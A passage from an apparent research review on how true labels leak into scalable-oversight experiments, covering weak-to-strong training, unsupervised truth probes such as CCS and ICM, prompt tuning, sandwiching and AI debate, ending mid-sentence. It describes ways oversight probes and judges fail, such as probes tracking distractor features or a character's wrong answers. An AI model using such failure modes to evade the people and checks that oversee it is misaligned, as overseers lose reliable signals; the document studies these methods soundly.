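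The study used 25 datasets, most of which were also in the original. On four of them, every model scored almost perfectly, leaving no gap to recover. The student beat its supervisor on the other 21, so the basic effect does not depend on using true labels to decide when to stop training. The experiment doesn't show how much PGR the team lost by using weak labels for that decision, because it didn't compare the results with true-label stopping.

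EleutherAI then tried several ways of improving on this, with mostly negative results. Retraining a fresh student on the first student's answers did not help consistently, and neither did removing or relabelling the examples on which a probe of the student's activations disagreed with the supervisor. EleutherAI also compared probes with different settings and layers by their scores on true labels, but found no combination that was clearly better. Hidden supervision normally makes a method look better than it is, so it is no reason to doubt these negative results.

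The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). This is consistent with the original study, where the confidence loss also had little effect with models this close in size. A team could mislead itself by picking whichever loss had the higher true score on each dataset, because the resulting average would be better than with either loss alone, even if the differences were mostly noise.

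The EleutherAI team concludes that people supervising superhuman models would also need a "validation set", with a signal more reliable than ordinary human judgement, to check that the models generalize well. This is reasonable for deployment, but in a weak-to-strong experiment it means counting that signal in the method's label budget.

### When early stopping is necessary

Theory suggests that early stopping is essential in some weak-to-strong experiments and unnecessary in others. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies a case where it is essential. The supervisor and student are networks with a random, fixed first layer, and they differ only in width. The supervisor fits the true labels as well as its limited width allows. The student is infinitely wide and trains on the supervisor's outputs for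 unlimited data.

Before training, this student predicts zero for everything. After unlimited training, it has exactly the supervisor's error. During training, it learns the simpler parts of the supervisor's function sooner than the complicated parts, which contain most of the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the right time therefore keeps what the supervisor learned correctly and leaves out many of its mistakes. At best, the student's error is about the square of the supervisor's. If the supervisor's squared error is 0.1 on a scale where always predicting zero scores 1, the student's can fall to about 0.01.

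The best stopping time depends on the true function, which nobody knows in a real oversight problem. In these networks, learning a component of degree k (a measure of its complexity) takes time roughly proportional to d^(k+1), where d is the number of input dimensions. With 20 dimensions, a degree-four component takes about 400 times as long to learn as a degree-two component. When the true function contains both, the best stopping time for one can be wrong for the other. Oliveira and Paquette give an example where the best student error is about the supervisor's error to the power 5/3, instead of its square. Ignoring constant factors, a supervisor error of 0.001 would lead to a student error of 0.00001 instead of 0.000001.

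If the supervisor can learn every component of the true function, the student does far better than its supervisor over a wide range of stopping times, so training need not stop at exactly the best one. The range ends when the student starts to learn components at the limit of the supervisor's capacity. In this model, that limit depends on the supervisor's width, which the experimenters know, so they could stop training shortly before the range ends without using any true labels. However, if the true function contains a component that the supervisor can't learn, no stopping time gives more than a modest improvement, and the experimenters can't rule out such a component from the supervisor's labels alone. These results also assume that the networks behave like a simpler Gaussian model, which agrees closely with simulations.

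A student with limited data can sometimes beat its supervisor without stopping early. Oh and colleagues trained students on different numbers of examples labeled by a supervisor with 85% accuracy. With 75 examples, the student fitted every weak label and ended up no better than its supervisor. With 2,000, it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, but still beat its supervisor. With 20,000, it became almost perfect early in training and then got worse.

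They found a similar pattern on altered pictures of handwritten digits, with the number of training passes fixed at 300. The student was 1.4 points worse than its supervisor with 500 examples, 2.4 points better with 1,000, and 0.7 points better with 2,500. Scores varied by 1 to 4 points from run to run, so the decline after 1,000 examples is uncertain.

Researchers can also tune the amount of weakly labelled data. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses linear models trained until they fit their labels, and finds that an intermediate number of examples works best. It also cites a study of language models in which too many labels from the teacher eventually removed the student's advantage. Researchers who try several dataset sizes and report the one with the best true score are using true labels much as they would to choose a checkpoint, even if they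 train every student to the end.

### Choosing between supervisors

Researchers with several weak supervisors also have to decide which to use. The most accurate supervisor isn't always the best teacher, because a particular student is less likely to learn some mistakes than others. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves that unlabelled data isn't enough to make this choice in general, even for simple linear students.

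They construct two possible worlds that have the same inputs, supervisors and trained students, and differ only in the true answers. In one world, a student trained on the first supervisor has a squared error 1 point higher than that supervisor's, and in the other its error is 3 points lower. For the second supervisor, the results are reversed. Without true labels, a team would observe the same data in both worlds, so no procedure could do better than a coin toss in both at deciding whether training on a given supervisor helps. The reasoning is similar to that in the earlier example with pointed ears, but here the team also has the weak labels and still can't answer the question.

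Very little information is missing, however. For any two models A and B, the difference in squared error is

Error of A − error of B = average of A² − average of B² − 2 × average of [truth × (A − B)]

A team can calculate the averages of A² and B² from unlabelled data. The only unknown is a single number describing how the truth relates to the difference between the models' predictions. Li and Cai show that, with m supervisors and a linear student, choosing how much weight to give each supervisor requires at most m − 1 such numbers. The number of true labels needed to estimate them depends on how many there are, not on the size of the student's internal representation.

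The same algebra applies to checkpoints. When each question has two possible answers, only the questions on which two checkpoints disagree affect which one is more accurate. If they disagree on 60 of 1,000 questions, labelling those 60 ranks them exactly as labelling all 1,000 would. This helps someone who can get only a few reliable labels, but it also means that an experimenter who looks at a few dozen answers can supply almost all the information needed to choose between the checkpoints.

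### Labels in more recent experiments

Later studies also use true labels at other points in the process. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) follows the original study's evaluation protocol and uses the true labels to balance right and wrong options for each question. Its supervisors were between 9.6 and 11 points less accurate than their ceilings. With gaps this narrow, each point of accuracy adds 9 or 10 points of PGR.

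*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proposes a score, computed from the models' internal representations, that predicts how well weak-to-strong training will work. In two experiments, the researchers used the same settings for the score on all datasets. In a third, they tried up to 98 combinations of settings for each dataset and reported the best result, which they could identify only by using the students' true performance. The correlation between the score and actual performance stayed at around 0.6 or higher for every combination, so the score would have been informative without this tuning, though less so than the best result suggests.

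Among these studies, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) make the largest use of true labels and state it most openly. In *Trust Functions*, they train a small network to predict from the weak supervisor's activations whether its answer is correct. They train this filter on true labels from one benchmark, apply it to the supervisor's answers on another, and give the student only the answers it rates most likely to be correct. For example, to test general knowledge, they train the filter on a large collection of exam questions and use it on five other sets of multiple-choice questions.

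In five of eight comparisons on these questions, students trained on filtered weak labels did about as well as students trained on true labels from the target task, and in one they did significantly better. The gains were particularly large for a 13-billion-parameter student, which scored 73.8% before training, 74.7% after training on randomly chosen weak labels, 80.9% after training on filtered ones and 81.2% after training on true labels.

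Uzunoğlu and colleagues use the untrained student's score as the baseline for recovery, instead of the supervisor's. By their measure, ordinary weak labels recovered 12% of the possible improvement and filtered ones 96%. PGR starts from the supervisor's score, which was only 43.1%, so the same results become 83% and 99%. Even the untrained student would have had a PGR of 81%. Starting from the untrained student's score shows much more clearly what the filter added, but it also makes the result more sensitive to selection, because one extra point of accuracy adds about 14 points to their measure and fewer than 3 to PGR.

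They justify the filter's labels by pointing out that answers are often plentiful for well-studied tasks and scarce for the task of interest. In mathematics, they trained the filter on a standard benchmark and applied it to harder competition problems, which fairly imitates having answers only for easier questions. The general-knowledge result is a weaker test, because people can mark both sets of questions. The filter also became less reliable when the task changed form, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. A real overseer would therefore have labels for the filter only if people could mark another task that closely resembles the task of interest.

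## Where do labels enter methods that claim to find truth without supervision?

Unlike the previous experiments, unsupervised elicitation uses no weak supervisor. It tries to find the true answers in a pretrained model's own activations or predictions. The two best-known methods use no true labels during training. Researchers do use labels before training, when they put the dataset together, and afterwards, when they decide which end of a probe's output means "true" or which layer to take the probe from.

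### How contrast-consistent search works

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. The idea is that a statement and its negation can't both be true, and that few other features inside a model should behave this way. CCS has four steps:

1. Turn each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
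2. Run the model on both and record its activations at one layer.
3. Subtract the average activation of all "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
4. Train a probe that turns each activation into a probability p of being true, by minimising a loss over all the pairs.

For one pair, the loss is

Loss = [p(yes) + p(no) − 1]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

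The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises uncertainty. A probe that gives both statements 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, while one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01. Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 doesn't change the loss, so training finds a direction in the activations without determining which end means "true".

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on true labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues used the last layer by default, trained each probe ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss, all without labels. But they used labels to choose the sign, scoring the predictions both ways round on the test set and reporting the better accuracy.

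### What the sign is worth

Suppose a probe separates true statements from false ones well, but the team reads it backwards and gets 15% of the questions right. Reversing the reading gives 85%. This choice uses at most one bit of information from the labels, but it raises accuracy by 70 points. A team without labels could toss a coin and would average 50% over many such probes, so using labels to choose the direction adds 35 points on average. The gain carries over to new questions, where the probe will also get about 85%.

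Finding the sign of an accurate probe takes very few labels. One labelled question picks the right sign for this probe 85% of the time, and a majority vote over five picks it 97% of the time. For a weaker probe, whose two readings are 60% and 40% accurate, even 25 labels give the right sign only about 85% of the time.

Choosing the sign of a useless probe only inflates its score. A probe that guesses at random on 100 questions will typically score about 4 points above or below 50%, so with the better sign it averages 54%. If the team also takes the best of 32 layers, and the layers are independent, the average rises to about 62%. On new questions it would fall back to 50%. The effect is smaller when layers resemble one another, as real ones do, and when test sets are larger. On 400 questions, the size of most test sets in the CCS experiments, choosing the sign alone would lift a useless probe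 to only 52%, so luck of this kind can't explain 71.2%.

A comparison with random directions better shows how much the sign contributed. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) tested CCS on five datasets with activations from several models. CCS averaged 71.1%, while probes with random, untrained weights averaged 63.9%. A random direction is as likely to point towards "false" as towards "true", so the random probes would average 50% if labels weren't used to choose their signs. Labels therefore account for about 14 points of the random probes' score, and CCS training adds about 7 more.

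Burns, Ye and colleagues describe a way to find which side of the probe means "true" without labels. If the probe puts two statements, A and B, on opposite sides, one is true and the other false, so the combined statement "A and B" must be false. The side where the combined statement lands is the "false" side. They say this is possible in principle if the model can evaluate combined statements, but they didn't use it for their results.

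A team could also choose the sign using a few easy questions that people can answer, but this works only if the direction means the same thing on the hard questions. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes how that can fail. If the true answer to every labeled question is also the one the instructions prescribe, the team can't tell from the labels whether a probe tracks the truth or the prescribed answer. On questions where the two are opposites, a probe that tracks the prescribed answer ranks false answers above true ones. Reversing the probe would restore its score, but the team would need labels for the new questions to know that it should be reversed.

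### How choosing the sign can hide a failure

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the CCS loss doesn't single out truth. For any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z, a probe can assign 1 to the "Yes" statement and 0 to the "No" statement when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. This probe's loss is exactly zero. The proof shows that such probes can exist, but not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

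In one experiment, researchers randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of prompts about film reviews. Many of the Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) probes learned to tell the two words apart, and their accuracy at identifying whether the reviews were positive fell to chance.

Another experiment used a character called Alice, who sorted texts by topic and was always wrong about texts on companies. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers for those texts, although the probes differed only in their random starting values. Farquhar and colleagues noticed this because they chose the sign using only texts on other topics. If they had chosen it using the company texts, a probe that reproduced all of Alice's mistakes would have scored 100% instead of 0%, because they would have flipped its sign. Keeping only the probe with the highest accuracy on the true labels would also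 have hidden the problem, since about half of the probes gave the right answers.

### Layers, starting values and other settings

Burns, Ye and colleagues found that middle layers did better than the last layer in two of their models, which gives later researchers a reason to compare layers. The training loss rewards confidence, so it is an unreliable way to choose among them. In a test by Fry and colleagues on a set of yes/no questions, a probe on one model's encoder (the part that reads the input) seemed much more confident than a probe on its decoder (the part that writes the output). But the encoder probe was right only 52.3% of the time, compared with 97.8% for the decoder probe.

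The starting values matter too. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained 30 CCS probes per dataset on the same layer of one model. On some datasets the starting values made almost no difference, but on others the standard deviation of accuracy was as high as 16 points. It was 3 points in the earlier example of the twenty checkpoints, so using true labels to pick the best starting values could raise accuracy far more here. They found that the unreliable datasets were those whose paired statements don't isolate a single feature. They also derived a version of CCS with an exact solution, which performs about as well and doesn't depend on starting values. However, the solution is an eigenvector, whose sign is arbitrary, so the sign still has to be chosen.

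In Fry and colleagues' method, labels can enter through the choice of a setting called λ. The method's loss rewards a probe for placing the two statements of a pair far apart and penalises it when their midpoint strays from zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. The method averaged 71.8% with λ set to imitate CCS and 75.6% with λ chosen by a search against true labels. Fry and colleagues acknowledge that, although their loss is unsupervised, using it currently requires labels.

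Only part of the 3.8 points should count as the labels' contribution. With λ at zero, only the distance between the statements matters, and the method becomes principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the differences between paired statements vary most. PCA needs no labels and averaged 73.1%. A team that had chosen PCA in advance would have been only about 2.4 points behind.

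### Internal coherence maximization

Internal coherence maximization (ICM), the algorithm of Wen and colleagues, searches for a set of labels instead of a direction. It scores each set as a whole:

Score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

To compute mutual predictability, the algorithm shows the pretrained model all the examples and labels but one, and takes the log probability that the model gives to the missing label. It does this for every example and adds up the results. The sum is high when all the labels follow one concept that the model knows. It can also be high when every label is "true", which is why the score subtracts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both counting as right. The search then runs as follows:

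1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model considers most likely, given the labels so far.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent alternatives and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score, keep it with a probability that shrinks with the size of the drop and the length of the search.

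A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the start and about a 2% chance after 1,000 steps. Wen and colleagues then fine-tune the model on the final labels or put them in its prompt.

ICM is less prone to the sign problem than CCS because its labels are the words "True" and "False", which already have meaning for the model. When Wen and colleagues started the search with only wrong labels, accuracy dropped moderately but did not reverse.

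Their appendix suggests that labels played little part in choosing the settings. They lowered α based on the speed of the search, without using validation data. The number of starting examples is less clear, because they report that starting with none gave near-random performance, which they could only have known from true labels. But this is one setting with a similar value across tasks, so it can carry little information from the labels.

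Wen and colleagues were suspicious of their results, which nearly matched those from training on true labels. To rule out leakage, they repeated the experiment on different datasets and ran the algorithm on a copy of the data without the labels. One coauthor also replicated the findings with separate code and a different model.

These checks could still miss labels that enter through the contradiction rule. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions with several candidate answers each. The rule required two answers to the same question to get the same label if their true labels matched, and opposite labels if they didn't. For a question with four answers, this cuts the possible labellings from 16 to two, so ICM only has to choose between the correct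 labelling and its opposite. The paper by Wen and colleagues describes a different rule, that two different answers can't both be true, which needs no labels. The leak probably explains only part of the TruthfulQA result, since accuracy was only moderately lower when Wen and colleagues removed the contradiction rule.

They compared ICM with CCS on three tasks:

| Task | CCS, best layer and sign | ICM | Training on existing labels |
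|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (is this solution correct?) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA (is this answer true?) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca (which response is better?) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The existing labels for Alpaca are single judgements by crowdworkers, while the test labels are majority votes of four people. As noted earlier, the way CCS is reported favours it, so ICM's real advantage is probably larger than the table shows. CCS may not have worked at all on Alpaca, since the best of 32 independent, uninformative layers would average about 54% on the 933 test comparisons.

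Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code and original settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% during the search and then fell to about 46%. They declined to report the 75% because someone without labels would not have known to stop there. They also found that much simpler methods did nearly as well as ICM. One of them, *bootstrapping*, repeatedly puts the model's own predictions into the next prompt as examples. With contradictions removed at each round, it closed 83–100% of the gap between asking the model directly and prompting it with many true labels. Even examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap. High scores on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a method could replace supervision on harder problems.

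### Stress tests

Canavan and colleagues tested CCS, PCA, bootstrapping and several other methods on data with three difficulties absent from the usual benchmarks. In the first test, the data had another prominent feature besides truth. The second used training sets made up mostly or entirely of one class, and the third included questions without an objective answer.

One test used pairs of GSM8K solutions, one right and one wrong, and added a remark that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Another test asked the model which statements by politicians were factually correct. Nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Only the methods that combined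 many PCA directions avoided this.

The second test included telling safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, only one method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. (AUROC is the AUC described earlier, where 0.5 is guessing.) That method, a probe trained on true labels for the easy task of comparing the sizes of numbers, reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

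In the third test, the methods had to judge mathematical solutions mixed with political opinions. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured this on a scale where 50% means the scores for the two kinds of question are distributed identically. No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%.

The team chose the layer where CCS did best on unmodified GSM8K and gave each unsupervised probe whichever sign produced the higher AUROC. Choosing the sign can only raise a probe's score, so it strengthens the evidence that the probes fail. The choice of layer could help or hurt, depending on the task. A layer that suits CCS on mathematics may be a poor one for spotting malicious commands, so a bad result there doesn't prove that every layer would fail. Selecting the layer on unmodified GSM8K may also have inflated the CCS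 score there and exaggerated the drop caused by the professor's remark. This can't be the main explanation for the drop, because prompting methods, which have no layer to choose, also got worse.

The choices matter more for anyone who wants to rank the methods or use one of them. CCS benefited from a layer chosen to suit it, while the prompting methods had no such help. When researchers choose the sign by AUROC, no probe can score below 0.5. A probe that ranked malicious commands as safer than harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.25, would be reported as 0.75. The published scores therefore don't show whether a probe's sign stayed the same when the data changed, which someone without labels would need to know. AUROC also measures only ranking, so a user would still have to decide how suspicious a command must look before raising an alarm.

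### Supervision built into the dataset

Canavan and colleagues did not let their methods use the proportion of true labels in the training set or information about which questions had objective answers. In many earlier experiments, the dataset supplied both.

Burns, Ye and colleagues balanced the classes in every dataset, which requires true labels. They then adjusted the models' direct answers so that each of the two options came up half the time. Knowing the balance raised the accuracy of direct answers by 4.4 points, from 62.8% to 67.2%. CCS beat the adjusted answers by 4.0 points. The adjustment would do harm on unbalanced data, as would the half-and-half cut-off in the weak-to-strong confidence loss.

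CCS also depends on balance, because of the averages it subtracts in step 3. Suppose a model's activations contain a +1 for each true statement and a −1 for each false one. If "Yes" is right for half the questions, the "Yes" statements average 0 and the subtraction changes nothing. If "Yes" is right for 99% of them, the average is 0.98, so the true statements end up at 0.02 and the false ones at −1.98. Nearly all the "Yes" statements then have the same value, and truth has only 4% of the variance it had in the balanced case, which makes it easier for some other feature to dominate. If "Yes" is right for every question, the subtraction removes the truth feature completely.

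The results of Canavan and colleagues only partly fit this calculation. CCS and PCA did much worse on GSM8K when every training solution was correct. Training only on wrong solutions should be just as damaging, but both methods then did at least as well as with balanced data, which Canavan and colleagues call surprising.

Some datasets can be balanced without labels. If the task is to say which of two responses is better, a researcher can present each pair in both orders, and the claim that the first response is better will be true in exactly one of them (barring ties). But in the GSM8K test set that Shrivastava and colleagues used, every question comes with one right and one wrong solution. An overseer can generate two solutions to a hard problem, but without labels can't ensure that exactly one is right.

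Knowing that a pair contains one right answer can improve accuracy. If a score with bell-shaped noise classifies 70% of single solutions correctly, choosing the higher-scoring solution in each such pair is correct about 77% of the time. Shrivastava and colleagues did not let their methods compare candidate answers at test time, since a real user might have only one. But they put equal numbers of "True" and "False" labels in their prompts, and they describe their results as coming from "idealized conditions".

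Restricting a benchmark to questions with clear answers also helps, because it removes the cases where a confident reply is always a mistake. In a summary of their work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan and colleagues report that bootstrapping classified all the politically liberal opinions as correct. Some of the purely unsupervised methods learned to distinguish mathematics from politics instead of correct answers from incorrect ones. A mathematics-only benchmark would not have revealed either problem.

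## Does trying prompts on labelled examples count as supervision?

Trying prompts on labelled examples counts as supervision if the examples come from the target task, even when the finished prompt contains no examples. Researchers call a prompt *zero-shot* when it gives the model only an instruction, and *few-shot* when it adds a few solved examples. Both terms describe only what the model reads, so a prompt is still zero-shot if a researcher tried forty instructions on 500 labelled questions and published the best one.

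CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, is a similar case. Its developers reported high zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, noticed from the published code that the developers had tuned the prompts and class names extensively on the 1.28 million labelled images in ImageNet's training set. The developers reported a 5% gain from tuning the prompts alone.

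### The researcher as a channel

By the counting rule given earlier, choosing among forty fixed prompts can carry at most 5.3 bits of information about the labels. That limit doesn't apply when a person reads the model's mistakes and rewrites the prompt. Suppose a model sorts film reviews, and a researcher sees from its errors that sarcastic praise is labelled negative. The researcher then adds "treat sarcasm as criticism" to the prompt. That instruction is a labelling rule learned from true labels, and the process differs from training mainly in that a person did the learning.

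Mucsányi and colleagues compare the development of a model to a closed physical system. The system contains data, labels, built-in assumptions and the knowledge of the people involved, and no new information about the deployment task should appear inside it. Prompt revision can easily break this rule, because researchers can use what they know from the labels to revise the prompt.

Trying prompts on labelled examples is also the hardest form of hidden supervision to audit. A checkpoint search leaves saved files, and a hyperparameter search usually leaves a script. But researchers often keep no record of rejected prompts, and may not remember which wrong answer led to which phrase.

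Label use is easier to check when a program adjusts the prompt than when a person does. Automatic prompt optimizers generate rewrites, score them on labelled examples and keep the best, so their settings record how many labels they used. Hu and Tang's program used between 16 and 256. A person who spends an afternoon adjusting a prompt may consult just as many without counting them.

### Choosing a prompt without spare labels

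Perez and colleagues asked how well few-shot prompting works when the researcher has only the solved examples that go into the prompt. They tested nine language models, with between 82 million and 175 billion parameters, on recalling 41 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born. For each kind, they had five solved examples and an average of about 12 prompt wordings, and they compared two ways of choosing a wording.

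*Cross-validation* hides one of the five examples, shows the model the other four, and records the probability the model gives to the hidden example's answer. It repeats this for each example and selects the wording that made the hidden answers most probable.

*Minimum description length* selects the wording that would let someone transmit the answers in the fewest bits. An answer to which the model assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so an answer with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/8 takes three. The model predicts the first answer without any examples, the second after seeing the first, and so on, and the bits for all the answers are added up. Because the order of examples affects the predictions, Perez and colleagues averaged both measures over all 120 possible orders.

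Both rules did only slightly better than picking a prompt at random. They closed 20–40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one, and their choices were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best. For most model sizes, the chosen prompt beat the average one only about 55% of the time, and in roughly a quarter of cases it was around 13 points worse. Using up to 40 solved examples did not clearly help. A smaller model with a prompt chosen on held-out labels often outperformed a larger model whose prompt was chosen without them.

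Some of the 5 to 7 points is probably luck. Perez and colleagues estimated each wording's accuracy on 120 questions per kind of fact, and apparently used the same questions to pick the best wording and to score it. With 120 questions, the noise in a score is about 4 points. The comparison with random choice doesn't have this problem, so the finding that both rules barely helped is more certain than the exact size of the shortfall.

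Perez and colleagues found much the same with hyperparameters. ADAPET, then a leading few-shot method, trains a model on 32 labelled examples. But its developers had also used a validation set to decide when to stop training and to choose one other setting. When Perez and colleagues chose among the 16 combinations of these settings using only the 32 examples, performance fell by 2–10% across eight tasks. The average score was 73.0 with cross-validation and 73.4 with minimum description length, compared with 73.9 for a random combination and 77.2 for the best.

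This put ADAPET behind two older methods, which had published averages of 74.1 and 76.8. Those methods may also have had hidden supervision. Their developers reported choosing hyperparameters by educated guess, but Perez and colleagues doubt that anyone could have designed such elaborate algorithms without looking at validation results.

### How sensitive are current models?

Choosing prompts by true labels helps a lot only if results vary widely between prompts. *Prompt sensitivity*, the tendency of a model's answers to change with the wording or layout of a question, was large in the models of 2023 and 2024. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews studies that found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning. In one study, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scored 9% with its worst prompt and about 55% with its best. Another study,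 of 20 models and 39 tasks, found that rewording the instructions changed which models ranked highest.

More recent experiments still find large effects. According to *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), changing only the character that separates the examples in a few-shot prompt can shift accuracy by 30 points. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked models to prioritise genes from the same experimental data using two similar instructions. Each instruction could give nearly the same list every time, yet the two lists differed. The instructions had slightly different emphases, so wording alone doesn't explain all of the difference. This is why repeating an experiment with the published prompt is a poor check for hidden supervision, because the answers may be perfectly repeatable and still depend on a phrase that someone chose for its score on labelled examples.

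Strong models may be less sensitive to the choice of prompt than weak ones. In a 2026 debate experiment discussed below, simplifying the judge's prompt changed a smaller model's score by 8 points but a larger model's by less than 2. In the Llama 2 results, however, scores varied slightly more between prompts for the 70-billion-parameter version than for the 7-billion-parameter version. Even if strong newer models are less sensitive, prompt choice would still matter in oversight research, which deliberately uses weak judges to stand in for people who know less than the system they supervise.

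### Experts who stay out until the end

Many experiments with assisted judges follow a design called *sandwiching*, which comes from Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Researchers pick a task on which a model is potentially better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get the model to do the task well, and experts judge the result. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to get good health advice from a language model. When a reader proposed that "no data from the experts should be involved in the training process", Cotra endorsed this as a major goal.

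Bowman and colleagues divide such research into two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts work with the model until they are satisfied, and experts then evaluate the outcome. In the outer loop, researchers revise the oversight strategy and run the inner loop again. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) is a recent example. Users with little software expertise direct a model that turns their requests into software, and the expert evaluator takes no part in producing it, which keeps expert knowledge out of the inner loop.

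Expert knowledge can still influence the choice of strategy through the outer loop. Suppose a team tries ten strategies, such as asking the model for quotations or questioning it about each possible answer separately. Nine fail the experts' evaluation and the tenth passes. No participant has spoken to an expert, but the team used the experts' answers to select the strategy. The team has shown that a successful strategy exists, but not that non-experts could have recognised it. That is why Bowman and colleagues aim for success at the first attempt.

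Bowman and colleagues relaxed the rules further in their own experiment. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot, and saw the correct answer after each one. The researchers gave this feedback so that participants could learn which ways of questioning the chatbot worked, and they acknowledge that a real overseer would not have it. With the chatbot's help, participants averaged 75.4% on specialised exam questions and 76.8% on questions about long stories. The best results for the chatbot alone were 65.6% and 66.9%.

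Participants' accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the questions, so the feedback may have contributed little. But with eight people answering 50 questions in each half, that average has noise of about 3 points, and people could have learned the most useful lessons within the first few questions.

Bowman and colleagues also used true labels to decide whose results counted. On each task, they excluded one of the five participants for doing far too well without help, scoring 84% on one task when the others averaged 57%, and 89% on the other when the others averaged 49%. These participants weren't non-experts in the sense the design requires, so excluding them was reasonable, but they note that it also made it harder to observe cases where the chatbot fails to help.

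The team had tried out the task extensively themselves, so they avoided a common mistake by running everything on questions from the benchmarks' validation sets and describing them as validation questions.

### Debate about a story the judge hasn't read

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) took more care than most to keep true labels out of their prompts. In their experiments, two copies of a model read a science-fiction story and argue for different answers to a question about it. A judge who hasn't read the story picks the winner. A program marks the debaters' quotations as verified if they appear in the story. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. For model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

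Khan and colleagues tuned the debaters' prompts for *win rate*, meaning how often the judge sides with a debater. Every debater argues for both answers in turn, so calculating its average win rate doesn't require knowing which answer is right. Tuning for the judge's accuracy would have used labels. It would also have rewarded debaters for admitting that they were defending a wrong answer, which they sometimes did. Such admissions made the judge more accurate, but they don't help an overseer when the model itself doesn't know the right answer. They also lower a debater's win rate, so tuning for win rate discourages them.

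The judge's prompt depended on true labels. With early versions, the model judge gave unverified quotations as much weight as verified ones. Khan and colleagues diagnosed this on 150 questions by marking either the correct or the incorrect debater's quotations as unverified and measuring the judge's accuracy. They then made the instructions stricter. Their description of the test doesn't identify which of the study's question sets the 150 came from. They could have found the same fault without an answer key, though, by measuring how often the judge sided with a debater before and after they marked that debater's quotations as unverified. This part of the prompt could therefore probably have been developed without labels.

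The final questions were mostly separate from those used in development. For model judges, the team ranked debaters on 291 questions and measured accuracy on 400 others. For human judges, it ran seven pilots with 144 questions in total, varying the debaters' prompts, the length of arguments and other details. The main test then used 47 questions that were new to the human judges but came from the same two pools as the questions for the model experiments. The pilots gave little opportunity for selection, because human accuracy with debate stayed between 86% and 92% in all of them and in the main test.

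Khan and colleagues' recruitment of human judges is a good example of using labels only where an overseer would have them. They trained 30 people on easier questions and showed them the correct answers. They then used hard questions to cut the group to 21, based only on how often people agreed with one another and how well they explained their decisions. They cite Perez and colleagues as their reason for not using accuracy. When they checked accuracy afterwards, it ranked the judges in much the same order as agreement did.

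True labels had more influence on the choice of task. Khan and colleagues had previously tried debate on ten benchmarks where the judge had the same information and ability as the debaters. On nine of them, debate did worse than simpler ways of asking a single model. It also failed to help when the judge was a weaker model. They report these failures and recommend tasks where the judge lacks information that the debaters have. But someone with a new, unlabelled task would need to know whether it resembles the story questions or the benchmarks on which debate failed.

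### Debate about computer programs

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on tasks where the judge sees everything. In the main programming experiment, a 122-billion-parameter model writes a solution and argues for it, and a second copy of the model acts as a critic that agrees or disagrees. A 35-billion-parameter judge then decides whether the solution is correct. The baseline is *consultancy*, in which the judge hears only from the model that wrote the solution. The score is macro-F1, which averages performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by accepting every solution.

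The original prompt told the judge to distrust the model's defence of its own solution, to work through an example, and to reject a solution only if it could name an input on which the program fails. Elasky and colleagues read transcripts in which the judge had accepted a solution after the opening statements and then rejected it after the full debate, although both debaters considered it correct. The judge had often invented a counterexample, sometimes with faulty arithmetic. They removed these instructions and judged the same debates again, with both the original judge and a larger one:

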